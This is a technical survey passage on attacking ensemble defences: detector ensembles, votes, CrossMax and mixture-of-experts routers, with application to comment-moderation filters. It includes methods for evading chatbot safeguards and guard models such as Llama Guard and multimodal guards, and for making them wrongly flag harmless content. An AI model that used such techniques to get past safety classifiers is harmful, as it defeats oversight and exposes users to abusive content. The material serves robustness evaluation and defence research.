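*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. It added three published detectors of adversarial images to an ordinary image classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The first detector was a network trained to separate original images from adversarial ones. The second did the same using the classifier's inner layers, and the third measured how unusual an image looked in the classifier's last hidden layer. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it.

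He et al. assumed an attacker who knew everything about the system. They replaced the three detectors' verdicts with the largest of the three scores, which has a usable gradient, and searched for images that the classifier mislabelled while that score stayed below the threshold. The average distortion needed, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered images with pixel values from 0 to 1, was 0.11 without detectors and 0.18 with all three. He et al. judged the change still imperceptible after this increase of about 60%.

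They suspected transfer as the reason for so small an increase and tested it by attacking each detector alone.

| Images made to evade | Also evade the image detector | Also evade the inner-layer detector | Also evade the last-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Last-layer detector | 21% | 18% | – |

The last-layer detector added little, because almost every image that got past either of the other two also got past it. Only about half of the images that fooled one of those two also fooled the other, so transfer can't fully explain why the combined system failed. The attack on the full system searched for images that got past all three detectors at once, so it didn't rely on transfer.

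He and colleagues also attacked a larger ensemble on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It combines one general classifier with specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. The defence assumed that no attack would fool them all. Ten specialists handle any given digit, so the attacker had to make eleven networks give the same wrong answer. The attack succeeded on every image tested, with 81% more distortion than a single classifier required. If the eleven networks were equally hard to fool and their gradients were at right angles, the attack would need √11 ≈ 3.3 times the distortion for a single classifier, but He and colleagues measured only 1.8 times. The comparison is rough, but the lower figure is what one would expect if the networks had much in common.

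These experiments used small images and an attacker with full access. They show that the number of classifiers in an ensemble is a poor guide to how much effort an attack takes, but the 60% figure doesn't transfer to comments, where distance between pixels has no meaning.

### When seven members do the work of one

Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment is closer to moderation. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an openly available chatbot model, and attacked them with prompts asking for harmful content. One safeguard is a guard model, a language model that classifies prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. Another flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, a third looks for odd tokens, and two probes read the chatbot's internal activations. The other two don't block anything themselves. One adds an instruction that encourages refusal, and the other takes a vote over several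 slightly garbled copies of the prompt. An attack succeeds only if it gets past all seven, which makes this a block-if-any rule. Alotaibi and Ahmed call it a "unanimity veto".

With no safeguards, the attack obtained harmful answers to 74% of 100 requests, averaged over three runs. The guard model alone reduced this to 3%, and the voting safeguard alone to 65%. Each of the other five left it between 72% and 75%. All seven together allowed 2%, statistically indistinguishable from the guard model alone. On 800 prompts produced by the attacks, the guard model blocked 786, while the improbable-text filter and one of the probes blocked none. For this kind of prompt, an attacker facing all seven safeguards in practice has to fool only the guard model. The guard model let 19% through under a different attack, in which another language model rewrote the prompts.

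Without the guard model, the remaining six safeguards let 57% of requests through. Multiplying their individual rates, which assumes they fail independently, predicts 14%. Much of this gap comes from the chatbot, Vicuna, rather than from similarities between the safeguards. Some harmful requests are easier to get Vicuna to answer than others, whichever safeguards surround it, and multiplying the rates counts Vicuna's own refusals six times. Even with no safeguards, success on individual requests had a correlation of 0.62 between two runs of the attack. No pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation.

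This finding complicates the account of transfer above. Mamede and colleagues could trace joint failures to what their detectors shared, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed could not separate such an effect from the difficulty of the requests. A comment filter has no chatbot that might refuse, so that source of dependence disappears. Some abusive comments may still be easier than others to disguise from any classifier, for instance because they contain no insulting word.

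A more careful estimate than multiplication is to attack each safeguard separately and count the requests that succeeded against every one. For the six safeguards, this gave 47%, still below the measured 57%. The estimate was also 7 to 9 percentage points too low for all four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested. An operator who tests safeguards one at a time may therefore overestimate the protection of the combined filter.

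### False flagging needs only one member

Under block-if-any, an attacker who wants harmless content blocked needs to fool only one member, and can choose the weakest. The clearest measurements for images come from *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which attacked four guard models with publicly available parameters. Each model examines an image together with a user's text and decides whether the request is safe. In the paper's scenario, the attacker puts slightly altered pictures of everyday scenes online. Other people download them and use them in ordinary requests, for example to an image-editing service, and the service's guard model rejects those requests.

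The attacker knows the guard model's parameters but not the prompts that people will add, so Shi and colleagues avoided tuning each image to a particular prompt. Their method alters a harmless image so that the guard model's internal representation of it moves towards those of varied unsafe images. Using many unsafe images keeps the change from copying the details of a single picture. A second term in the surrogate loss rewards an "unsafe" verdict on some sample prompts.

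The experiments used 100 harmless images from each of two collections. Before the attack, the guard models flagged at most 0.4% of them. Afterwards, with realistic requests that were not used to develop the attack, the success rate was between 70% and 86%, depending on the guard model, the image collection and the size of the change. Doubling the permitted change from 8/255 to 16/255 added only about 2 to 5 percentage points. JPEG compression, which is common when people upload pictures, reduced success against one guard model from 78% to 71%, and smoothing the image reduced it to 61%. The attacker could also make the guard model assign a harmless picture to a selected category of violence or sexual content, which succeeded in 77–81% of attempts.

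Shi and colleagues describe this threat as unexplored for multimodal guard models. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) had already demonstrated it for text in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*. They inserted a string of about 30 characters into the template that a user's software wraps around each request. With access to the parameters of Llama Guard 3, a text guard model, they found strings that made it block over 97% of harmless requests. This attack is harder to set up, because someone must first tamper with the user's software or persuade the user to adopt a bad template.

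Both studies attacked guard models one at a time, so what would happen to an ensemble is a matter of inference. Shi and colleagues also tried each altered image on the other three guard models and found that only 0.7–3.7% transferred, which they attribute to the models' different image encoders. Suppose an operator combined three of these models and the attacker had the parameters of one:

- Under block-if-any, one flag is enough, so the attack would succeed at least as often as it does against that model alone, or about 70–86% of the time.
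- Under a majority vote, at least one of the other two models would have to flag the image as well. At 3.7% each, that happens at most 7.4% of the time.
- If blocking required unanimity, the limit would be 3.7%.

Low transfer would protect a block-if-any ensemble against evasion, since another member would usually flag an image that got past the first. It gives no protection against false flagging. The low figures for the other two rules apply only when the attacker works from a single member. An attacker with all three members' parameters could optimise one image against two or three of them together, as He and colleagues did with their detectors, but none of these studies measured how well that works for false flagging.

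Block-if-any also produces false flags without any attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmless prompts through their seven safeguards and counted those that got no answer. Vicuna refused 8% with no safeguards and 39% with the worst single safeguard. At least one safeguard led to a refusal for 60% of the prompts when each ran separately, but running all seven together raised the figure to 83%. The extra 23 prompts had passed each safeguard when it ran alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these refusals to an interaction between the two safeguards that change how the chatbot generates its answer.

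## How can an attack be computed when the vote has no gradient?

An attacker who has the members' parameters can leave the vote out of the gradient calculation. The attacker chooses a surrogate loss, which is a smooth function of the members' scores, and follows its gradient in small steps, checking the real vote only to see whether the attack has succeeded. Choosing the surrogate is the hard part. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can finish with an input that the filter still blocks. The controlled experiments on this question used image classifiers, mostly on CIFAR-10, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the system.

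### Summing and averaging

Suppose each member of a filter has one logit for "block" and one for "allow", and let its margin mᵢ be the first minus the second. The member votes to block when its margin is positive, and its probability for "block" is

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−mᵢ))

To evade the ensemble, an attacker can lower the sum of the members' margins, which is an attack on the summed logits. The attacker can also lower the average probability, (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n, or raise the average of the members' losses. Member i's loss is −log pᵢ, which grows as the member becomes less sure that it should block.

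Averaging probabilities and averaging losses sound interchangeable, but they aren't. Because −log is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

−log((p₁ + … + pₙ)/n) ≤ −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n

The left side is the loss of the averaged ensemble and the right side is the average of the members' losses, so an attacker who raises the right side raises only an upper bound on the left. Suppose three members assign probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9 for the correct label. Their average loss is 2.37, but their average probability is still 0.60, which gives a loss of only 0.51. The comment stays blocked under both averaging and a majority vote, and 97% of the average loss comes from the one member the attacker has already fooled.

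The sum of the margins misleads in a different way. Suppose the members' margins are 0.4, 1.0 and 3.0, and the attacker can lower each one separately. Lowering the first by 0.45 and the second by 1.05 makes both negative, so the comment passes with one vote against it. But the sum only falls from 4.4 to 2.9, which is still positive, so an attacker who judged success by the sum would count this as a failure. Conversely, if the attacker lowers only the third margin, by 4.5, the sum drops to −0.1, but the first two members still block the comment.

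When n is odd, a majority blocks the comment exactly when the median margin is positive, so the attacker can use the median margin as a surrogate that always matches the vote. More generally, a filter that needs q flags blocks when the q-th largest margin is positive. For block-if-any, this is the largest margin, which is why He and colleagues could attack their three detectors through the largest score. The median's gradient is the gradient of whichever member currently has the median margin. When the attacker pushes that member's margin below another's, a different member becomes the median and the direction of attack changes. If the two members' gradients conflict, the attacker may spend many steps undoing earlier progress.

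### The weakest-member attack

Devvrit and colleagues proposed a greedy method for attacking a majority vote. Among the members that still give the right label, the attacker picks the one that is least sure of it:

k = argminᵢ ( 1[Fᵢ(x) = y] · pᵢ(y) + 1[Fᵢ(x) ≠ y] · 1 )

Here y is the right label, Fᵢ(x) is the label that member i gives, and pᵢ(y) is the probability that it assigns to y. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A fooled member gets the value 1, the highest possible, so the attacker leaves it alone. The attack repeats four steps:

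1. Run the current input through every member, and stop if the majority is already wrong.
2. Find the weakest member k with the formula.
3. Take one small step of an ordinary attack against member k alone.
4. If the total change now exceeds the permitted bound, bring it back within the bound.

With margins of 0.4, 1.0 and 3.0, the members' probabilities for "block" are 0.60, 0.73 and 0.95, so the attacker starts with the first member. Once that member's margin is negative, the attacker moves on to the second and never needs to flip the third. If steps against the second member push the first member's margin back above zero, the attacker returns to the first.

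Devvrit and colleagues also tried summing clipped margins, max(mᵢ, 0), so that a member adds nothing to the sum once it is fooled. In a more thorough version, the attacker runs this attack on every group of members just large enough to swing the vote and keeps the best result. An ensemble of three members has three such groups, each a pair, while an ensemble of nine has 126 groups of five.

The table shows how much each member's gradient contributes to the attacker's next step, in rounded shares. It assumes the gradients of the three margins have the same length. The last column shows the shares after the first member's margin has fallen to −3.0.

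| Surrogate | Weight on member i's gradient | Shares at margins 0.4, 1.0, 3.0 | Shares at margins −3.0, 1.0, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of margins | 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Average probability | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) | 50%, 41%, 9% | 16%, 69%, 16% |
| Average loss | 1 − pᵢ | 56%, 37%, 7% | 75%, 21%, 4% |
| Sum of clipped margins | 1 if mᵢ > 0, otherwise 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0%, 50%, 50% |
| Weakest member | 1 for member k, otherwise 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 100%, 0% |

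The average loss works well at first, when it concentrates on the two members closest to changing their votes. But once the first member has changed its vote, three quarters of each step goes toward fooling that member more thoroughly, which changes no more votes.

### A vote and a sum of the same three networks

Devvrit and colleagues developed these attacks in 2020 to test their own defence. They took three CIFAR-10 networks that had been trained on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images, a process called adversarial training. The training methods, PGD, TRADES and MART, used different loss functions. The researchers first combined the networks into an ensemble by summing their logits. Under AutoAttack, this ensemble had a robust accuracy of 51.9%, lower than the 54.9% of the MART network alone.

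This happened because the PGD network's confident errors outweighed the other two networks, which were mostly right. On the images made to fool the sum, the TRADES network was still right 65.5% of the time and the MART network 66.8%, but the PGD network only 48.8%. When the same three networks voted, robust accuracy was 57.4% under the strongest attack that Devvrit and colleagues found.

That figure depended heavily on the choice of attack. The next table gives the vote's robust accuracy under several attacks with a bound of about 8/255, including RayS, which uses only the final decision.

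| Attack on the three-network vote | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the summed logits | 65.2% |
| RayS | 62.6% |
| Clipped margins, most damaging pair of networks | 60.6% |
| Weakest member, with an attack that seeks the smallest sufficient change | 59.0% |
| Weakest member, with AutoAttack | 57.3% |

Using only the summed logits would have overestimated the vote's accuracy under attack by about eight percentage points. For a vote of three TRADES networks, the overestimate was only four points, presumably because similar networks tend to fail together, which makes the sum a better guide to the vote. In earlier tests with a simpler attack, summed logits reduced the accuracy of the three TRADES networks to 57.2%, slightly lower than the 58.9% left by the weakest-member rule. An evaluator therefore has to try several surrogates and report the lowest accuracy.

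The comparison between 51.9% and 57.4% is also a poor guide to how votes and sums compare in general. Devvrit and colleagues repeated it with about equally robust networks from five training methods. The best summed ensemble then reached 57.9% and the best vote 59.2%, a gap of 1.3 points instead of 5.5. Much of the vote's original advantage seems to have come from outvoting one weak network.

The researchers also looked for a way to choose the members with less compute. Seven candidate networks form 35 possible trios, and running a strong attack on every trio takes a lot of compute. Their method attacks single networks, each on its own share of about 4,500 images. For every trio, it then counts the altered images that at least two of the three networks still classify correctly. Trios score well when their members are individually robust and don't share weaknesses. The ranking had a correlation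 of about 0.5 with the trios' measured robust accuracy, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the best trio ranked in the top three in each of three runs. That trio reached 59.8% robust accuracy, only 2.2 points more than its strongest member reached alone.

### Why ensemble defences looked stronger than they were

Some ensembles looked robust because their developers stopped the attack too early. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested ADP, a defence that averages several networks' probabilities and trains the networks to disagree about the wrong labels. Its developers had reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of at most 0.01, using gradient attacks of only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, raising the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%, and three random restarts reduced it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts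 from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back towards the original. A few repetitions of this attack reduced robust accuracy to 0%. They had seen nothing in ADP's design that should hide gradients.

*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) identifies two causes of weak gradient attacks that are specific to ensembles. The first is the combining step, because a vote is flat and averaged probabilities become nearly flat when the members are very confident. The second is training for diversity. Many ensemble defences make the members' gradients point in different directions so that attacks won't transfer between members, and adding up these gradients gives an attacker a direction that works poorly against each member.

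Suppose, for example, that nine members have gradients of length 1, all at right angles to one another. A step of length 1 along the sum of the nine gradients lowers each margin by 1/√9 ≈ 0.33. A majority needs only five members, and a step of the same length along the sum of their gradients lowers each of those five margins by 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. The attacker therefore makes about a third more progress per step by ignoring the other four.

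MORA, whose name stands for "model-reweighing attack", gives each member a weight that measures how much the ensemble's margin would change if that member's margin changed. For a vote, Yu and colleagues first replace each yes-or-no verdict with a steep but smooth curve, whose steepness depends on a temperature τ. With two labels, their formula simplifies to

βᵢ = 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (τn) if mᵢ > 0, otherwise 0

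with pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−mᵢ/τ))

MORA sets the temperature τ to 0.1 for votes and 1 for averaged probabilities. At margins of 0.4, 1.0 and 3.0, a temperature of 0.1 gives the first member 99.7% of the weight, so against a vote MORA acts much like the weakest-member attack. A temperature of 1 gives the same shares as the average probability in the earlier table, except that fooled members get no weight. When the ensemble sums logits, every member not yet fooled gets the same weight. MORA recomputes the weights at every step and combines the reweighted logits with the ensemble's own logits in one loss.

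Yu and colleagues attacked four ensemble defences, ADP, GAL, TRS and Dverge, on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.01. GAL penalises members for having similar gradients. TRS does this too, and also makes the members' losses smoother. Dverge trains each member on adversarial examples made against the others. The table gives robust accuracy for ensembles of eight networks. The "developers' evaluation" column gives the accuracy Yu and colleagues measured when they ran each defence's original test on a voting version.

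| Defence | Vote, developers' evaluation | Vote, AutoAttack | Vote, MORA | Averaged probabilities, MORA | Summed logits, MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 30.1% | 9.2% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| GAL | 55.4% | 31.4% | 20.2% | 27.4% | 30.7% |
| TRS | 17.0% | 11.9% | 10.7% | 15.6% | 18.2% |
| Dverge | 56.9% | 50.0% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 60.5% |

AutoAttack still overestimated the robustness of the GAL vote by 11 points. In a separate test on averaged probabilities, MORA without the reweighting progressed faster than the full version for about ten steps and then stalled, while the full version kept improving. This fits the diagnosis that adding up all the gradients works until the attack has fooled the easy images.

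These results contradict the ranking that Devvrit and colleagues found. Yu and colleagues tested twelve combinations of defence and ensemble size. The vote was the least robust rule in nine of them, and summed logits were the most robust in ten. The difference may be due to the networks. One of the three networks that Devvrit and colleagues used was clearly weaker than the others, and a vote limits the damage a weak network can do. Yu and colleagues attacked networks that shared one design and had been trained together, so none was necessarily much weaker than the rest.

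With margins of 0.4, 1.0 and 3.0, an attacker can beat the vote by lowering the margins by 1.5 in total, because a vote ignores how confident the third member is. Beating the sum takes 4.4. But if the third member is easy to fool, an attack on that member alone can overturn the sum without changing the vote. Yu and colleagues likewise found that their attack sometimes fooled a summed-logit ensemble of eight while six members were still right.

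### Output codes

Error-correcting output codes replace the vote with a comparison of bit strings. Each label has a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s, and each member learns to predict one position in it. The system returns the label whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs. Suppose a filter with six members uses these codewords:

| Label | Codeword |
|---|---|
| Allowed | 000000 |
| Insult | 111100 |
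| Threat | 001111 |
| Spam | 110011 |

Every pair of codewords differs in four positions. If the members' outputs are rounded to 0 or 1, an attacker who wants an insult to pass as allowed has to flip at least three of the first four members, since flipping two produces only a tie. With just two labels, comparing codewords amounts to a vote, because a position is useful only if the two codewords differ there, so every useful member predicts either the label or its opposite.

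Tramèr and colleagues attacked a 2019 defence of this kind whose developers had reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.031. They became suspicious because the defence also appeared nearly 40% accurate at a bound of 0.5. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same plain grey square, which no classifier can recognise. The original attack must therefore have missed changes that would have fooled the defence, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

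The cause was the code that combined the networks, which squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took logarithms and applied a softmax. The attack's loss function then took another logarithm. Together, these steps were so numerically unstable that the gradients became useless. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing step and the first logarithm, and switched to a loss that works directly on the margins, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, from five random starting points, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at any step. This reduced accuracy to below 5%.

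Their attacker knew the codewords, and attacking a secret code is a different problem. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) defends output codes, reporting that they resist adaptive attacks better when the members are independent and the codewords are far apart. Yu and colleagues think output codes are not robust and that the added complexity may do harm.

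### The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" case

A more recent defence shows how hard gradient masking can be to notice, even for researchers who look for it. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built an ensemble out of a single image network. They gave the network four copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes, and attached a small classifier to each of many intermediate layers. They had observed that when an attack makes the final layer of an ordinary network classify a dog as a car, most earlier layers still represent it as a dog. An aggregation rule that ignores a few confidently wrong layers should therefore recover the right answer.

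Their rule, CrossMax, takes the members' logits for every label and works in three steps:

1. From each member's logits, it subtracts that member's highest logit, so the member's favourite label gets 0 and the others get negative numbers.
2. For each label, it subtracts the highest number that any member now gives that label.
3. For each label, it takes the median of the members' numbers, or the k-th highest (the third highest in the released code).

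The label with the highest result wins. The idea comes from Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a single very high bid can't set the price.

Suppose an attacker has thoroughly fooled the third of three members, and their logits for "block" and "allow" are (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 9). The sums are 3 and 9, so a summed-logit filter allows the comment. Step 1 of CrossMax turns the logits into (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−9, 0). Step 2 changes nothing here, because each label already has the highest logit from at least one member. The medians are 0 for "block" and −1 for "allow", so the comment is blocked. For a filter that only allows or blocks and has an odd number of members, the median version of CrossMax always gives the same result as a majority vote, apart from ties.

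CrossMax produces scores that change gradually with the input, unlike a count of votes. But each label's score comes from one member at a time, and that member changes as the attack proceeds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this switching as an advantage against attackers. It also makes the gradient unreliable for finding an attack, as with the gradient of a median.

Their best versions without adversarial training combined three such self-ensembles. Under AutoAttack with a bound of 8/255, these had robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels. The 48% was already about five points higher than the best published model's accuracy. Light adversarial training raised the two accuracies to about 78% and 51%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan judged gradient masking very unlikely, partly because changing the order of the steps or leaving one out made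 the defence much weaker. They also pointed out that attacks on their model produced changes that people could interpret, as researchers had previously seen with models that really were robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used the defence's public code to train models simpler than the best ones in the original paper. Under AutoAttack, these models had robust accuracies of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, in line with what the public code was supposed to achieve.

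Two checks suggested that AutoAttack was failing. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found it so full of spikes that small steps uphill or downhill would not help an attack. Much of the spikiness vanished when they switched off the model's randomness. They also retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack code should have found one for every image, but it did so for only 60% of them.

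Next they replaced CrossMax with a plain mean of the members' logits, and robust accuracy fell. This proved little, since it would also happen if CrossMax were a good defence. To decide between the two explanations, they took the adversarial images made against the mean version and ran them on the original CrossMax model. If CrossMax had been providing the robustness, most of these images should have failed. Many succeeded, and they lowered accuracy more than images made against CrossMax directly.

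The table shows the original model's robust accuracy as Zhang and colleagues improved the attack. The 500-step gradient attack is separate from AutoAttack, and each of the next three rows adds a refinement to the attack in the row above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
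| Gradients from the version with a mean | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the model's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of this attack and a second, similar one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax causes the largest single drop on CIFAR-10, though the later refinements together cause a drop about as large. The results come from 100 test images per collection, with a standard deviation of about 2 points over ten runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

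The mean is an inconsistent surrogate for CrossMax, just as a sum is for a vote, but it worked well here. One likely reason is that the members were layers of the same network, so an image that fools their mean probably fools many of them at once. This is less likely when the members are separately trained networks.

An earlier version of the attackers' own report gave wrong results because of a bug, which Fort found. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the final changes were up to ten times larger than the rules allowed. In the corrected version, one program saves the altered images and a separate one tests them on the original defence, which guards against such errors.

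### From pixels to comments

Text classifiers also have margins, so an attacker can choose among the same surrogates, but their gradients are harder to use. The members of an image ensemble all take the same pixels as input, so an attacker can add their gradients. In the forum's filter, the word model's gradient refers to whole words, the character model's to letters and the transformer's to fragments of words. The attacker can't add these directly, and would still have to turn any combined gradient into a change of wording.

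An attacker who sees the members' scores can do without gradients by trying possible edits one at a time and keeping the best. The surrogate then determines which edit counts as best. Suppose the filter's margins are 0.4, 1.0 and 3.0, the attacker may make two edits, and the effects of the edits add up:

| Edit | Word model | Character model | Transformer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
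| B | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.7 |
| C | 0 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

An attacker who minimises the sum of the margins chooses A and C. This leaves margins of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9, and all three members still block the comment. An attacker who targets the weakest remaining member chooses B and then C. This leaves margins of −0.1, −0.1 and 2.9, so the majority allows the comment. The failed attack has the lower sum, at 1.4 compared with 2.7.

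To cause a false flag, the attacker reverses the rule. The attacker looks at the members that still allow the content, picks the one closest to flagging it, and raises that member's margin.

The effects of real edits rarely add up this simply. Changing one word alters the context in which the transformer reads all the others, so edit C may have a different effect after edit B. An image attack can adjust after every tiny step, while a single changed word may fool one member and push another back over its threshold. MORA's weights are based on very small changes and may be a poor guide to changes as large as a new word. The weakest-member rule needs only the current scores, so it should adapt more easily, although the best edit against one member may still be a bad choice overall.

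The test that exposed CrossMax would also work for text. SAFER classifies many altered copies of a text and takes a vote, and Li and colleagues suspected that the vote merely hid score changes that an attacker could use. An evaluator could check this by finding texts that fool a version of SAFER that averages logits, then submitting them to the voting version. If most of them also fool that version, the vote adds little protection.

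Devvrit and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all measured their attacks on images, so we can't tell from their results how much a better surrogate would help against a comment filter, where useful edits are limited and too many destroy the message. Their attackers also had every member's parameters. Someone posting on a forum would usually have to run these attacks on substitute models, whose weakest member may not correspond to the weakest member of the real filter.

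## What changes when a router or a random draw picks the expert?

The attacks on votes and averages assume that every member scores every item. With top-k routing, only the experts that the router picks score the item. The router picks them based on the content, so an attacker who edits a comment can change which experts score it. A random draw also leaves out most experts, but the attacker can't influence the draw and can only resubmit the content in the hope of getting a different expert.

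### The jump at the router's boundary

Let sᵢ(x) be the score that expert i gives an item, and wᵢ(x) the weight that the router gives expert i, with weights that sum to 1. A smooth mixture uses all n experts:

s(x) = w₁(x)·s₁(x) + … + wₙ(x)·sₙ(x)

Top-k routing keeps only the k largest weights, so with k = 1 the output is the score of the expert with the largest weight.

Suppose the forum's router chooses between the character model and the transformer for the dialect comment, which they score 0.62 and 0.05. At router weights of 0.51 and 0.49, a top-1 filter outputs 0.62 and blocks the comment. If an edit shifts the weights to 0.49 and 0.51, the output drops to 0.05 and the comment passes, even if neither expert's score has changed. The same edit would move a smooth mixture's output only from 0.34 to 0.33.

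By the product rule, the gradient of the smooth mixture has two parts:

∇s = (w₁∇s₁ + … + wₙ∇sₙ) + (s₁∇w₁ + … + sₙ∇wₙ)

The first bracket describes how a change to the item alters the experts' scores, and the second how it shifts weight between experts. Under top-1 routing every weight is 0 or 1, so the second bracket is zero except at the boundary, where it is undefined. A gradient attack then targets only the currently selected expert, because the gradient does not show whether the router would send a slightly different item to an expert that lets it through.

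Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, worked out how much the router can add to a smooth mixture's sensitivity. For two experts and a simple linear router, the size of the second bracket is

w₁ · w₂ · |s₁ − s₂| · ‖u₁ − u₂‖

where u₁ and u₂ are the lists of numbers by which the router multiplies the input to rate each expert. The product w₁w₂ peaks at 0.25, when both experts have equal weight, and is only 0.09 at weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Steering the router therefore works best on items near the boundary between two experts that disagree about them.

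### Attacking the experts, the router or both

In an expert attack, the attacker searches for a change to the item that makes the experts err, treating the router's weights as fixed. In a router attack, the attacker searches for a change that alters the router's choice, without considering how the experts will score the altered item. A joint attack combines both aims in one surrogate loss. The router and the experts all receive the altered item, whichever the attacker targeted, so a router attack can also change an expert's score by accident.

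Puigcerver and colleagues attacked a layer-level mixture, an image classifier in which half of the transformer's feed-forward layers contained 32 small experts each. The router picked two of them for every patch of the image. They used PGD, the standard method of taking many small gradient steps, and aimed only to cause a wrong label. As a side effect, the attack changed up to about 20% of the router's choices in the first layer with experts, and about 50% in a stronger version. The mixture still made fewer errors under attack than a similar network without experts.

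Puigcerver and colleagues suspect that experts on either side of a routing boundary give similar outputs, which would make |s₁ − s₂| small in the formula above. Consistent with this, using more than two experts made almost no difference to accuracy under attack after they fine-tuned the models on ImageNet, a large photo collection. They also added the router's load-balancing loss, a training term that spreads inputs across the experts, to the attacker's objective, but this brought no significant gain.

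Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, attacked the router and the experts separately. Their image classifiers had four experts, each a whole network, and a single-layer top-1 router. They bounded the attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 2/255 on TinyImageNet, which has more labels. The router attack was the weakest in every test of the ordinarily trained models. They concluded that the experts are more vulnerable than the router and attributed this to the experts' greater complexity.

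Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, reached a different result with a model that recognises human actions in video clips. It also had four whole networks as experts and a top-1 router, but had undergone adversarial training. Their router attack differs from plain PGD in three respects:

- It pushes the router away from its original choice and towards the expert that had the lowest weight for the unaltered clip.
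- It rewards a large change in the router's output relative to the change in the clip.
- It adapts the step size to each video frame.

The joint attack adds this router loss to a similarly improved loss for the whole model. The table gives robust accuracy for both studies. The video results are for a bound of 8/255. All the attackers knew every parameter.

| Model and attack | No attack | Router | Experts | Whole model | Joint |
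|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, PGD | 92.1% | 54.7% | 3.1% | 52.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, AutoAttack | 92.1% | 55.2% | 3.0% | 14.3% | – |
| TinyImageNet, ordinary training, PGD | 82.1% | 59.0% | 29.2% | 34.5% | – |
| TinyImageNet, ordinary training, AutoAttack | 82.1% | 59.0% | 26.1% | 14.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, PGD | 79.1% | 78.9% | 73.9% | 53.7% | – |
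| Video, adversarial training, PGD | 49.8% | 42.2% | 32.0% | 22.1% | – |
| Video, adversarial training, tailored attacks | 49.8% | 18.1% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 5.0% |

The top row shows signs of gradient masking. An attacker of the whole model could also have used every image that the expert attack produced, so the model's true robust accuracy can't exceed 3.1%. PGD on the whole model left accuracy at 52.5% because the search failed. Zhang and colleagues note that top-1 selection can defeat gradient attacks, and they take the lowest of the three figures as the model's robustness. They also computed attacks on a smooth version that averages all four experts by their router weights. These attacks lowered the top-1 model's accuracy only from 52.5% to 46.0%, so the smooth mixture was a poor surrogate for it.

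### Why the studies disagree about the router

Under plain PGD, attacking the router does the least damage in both the image and video studies. The order changes only with the tailored attack, which takes the video model from 42.2% to 18.1% through the router alone. Zhang and colleagues did not test a comparable attack, so their finding that the experts are weaker applies to standard attacks and may not hold under a better one.

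Training probably also affects how much an attacker gains by targeting the router. After ordinary training, a direct attack on the CIFAR-10 experts already succeeds almost every time, so steering an image to another expert adds little. Adversarial training strengthens the experts that the router tends to pick and can leave the others fragile. Zhang and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10, where accuracy dropped sharply partway through training. They attribute the drop to the router sending altered images to a different expert. Wang and colleagues guessed that the expert with the lowest weight would be the weakest for a given clip. Targeting that expert reduced accuracy to 18.1%, compared with 23.5% under an otherwise identical router attack, so the guess seems roughly right.

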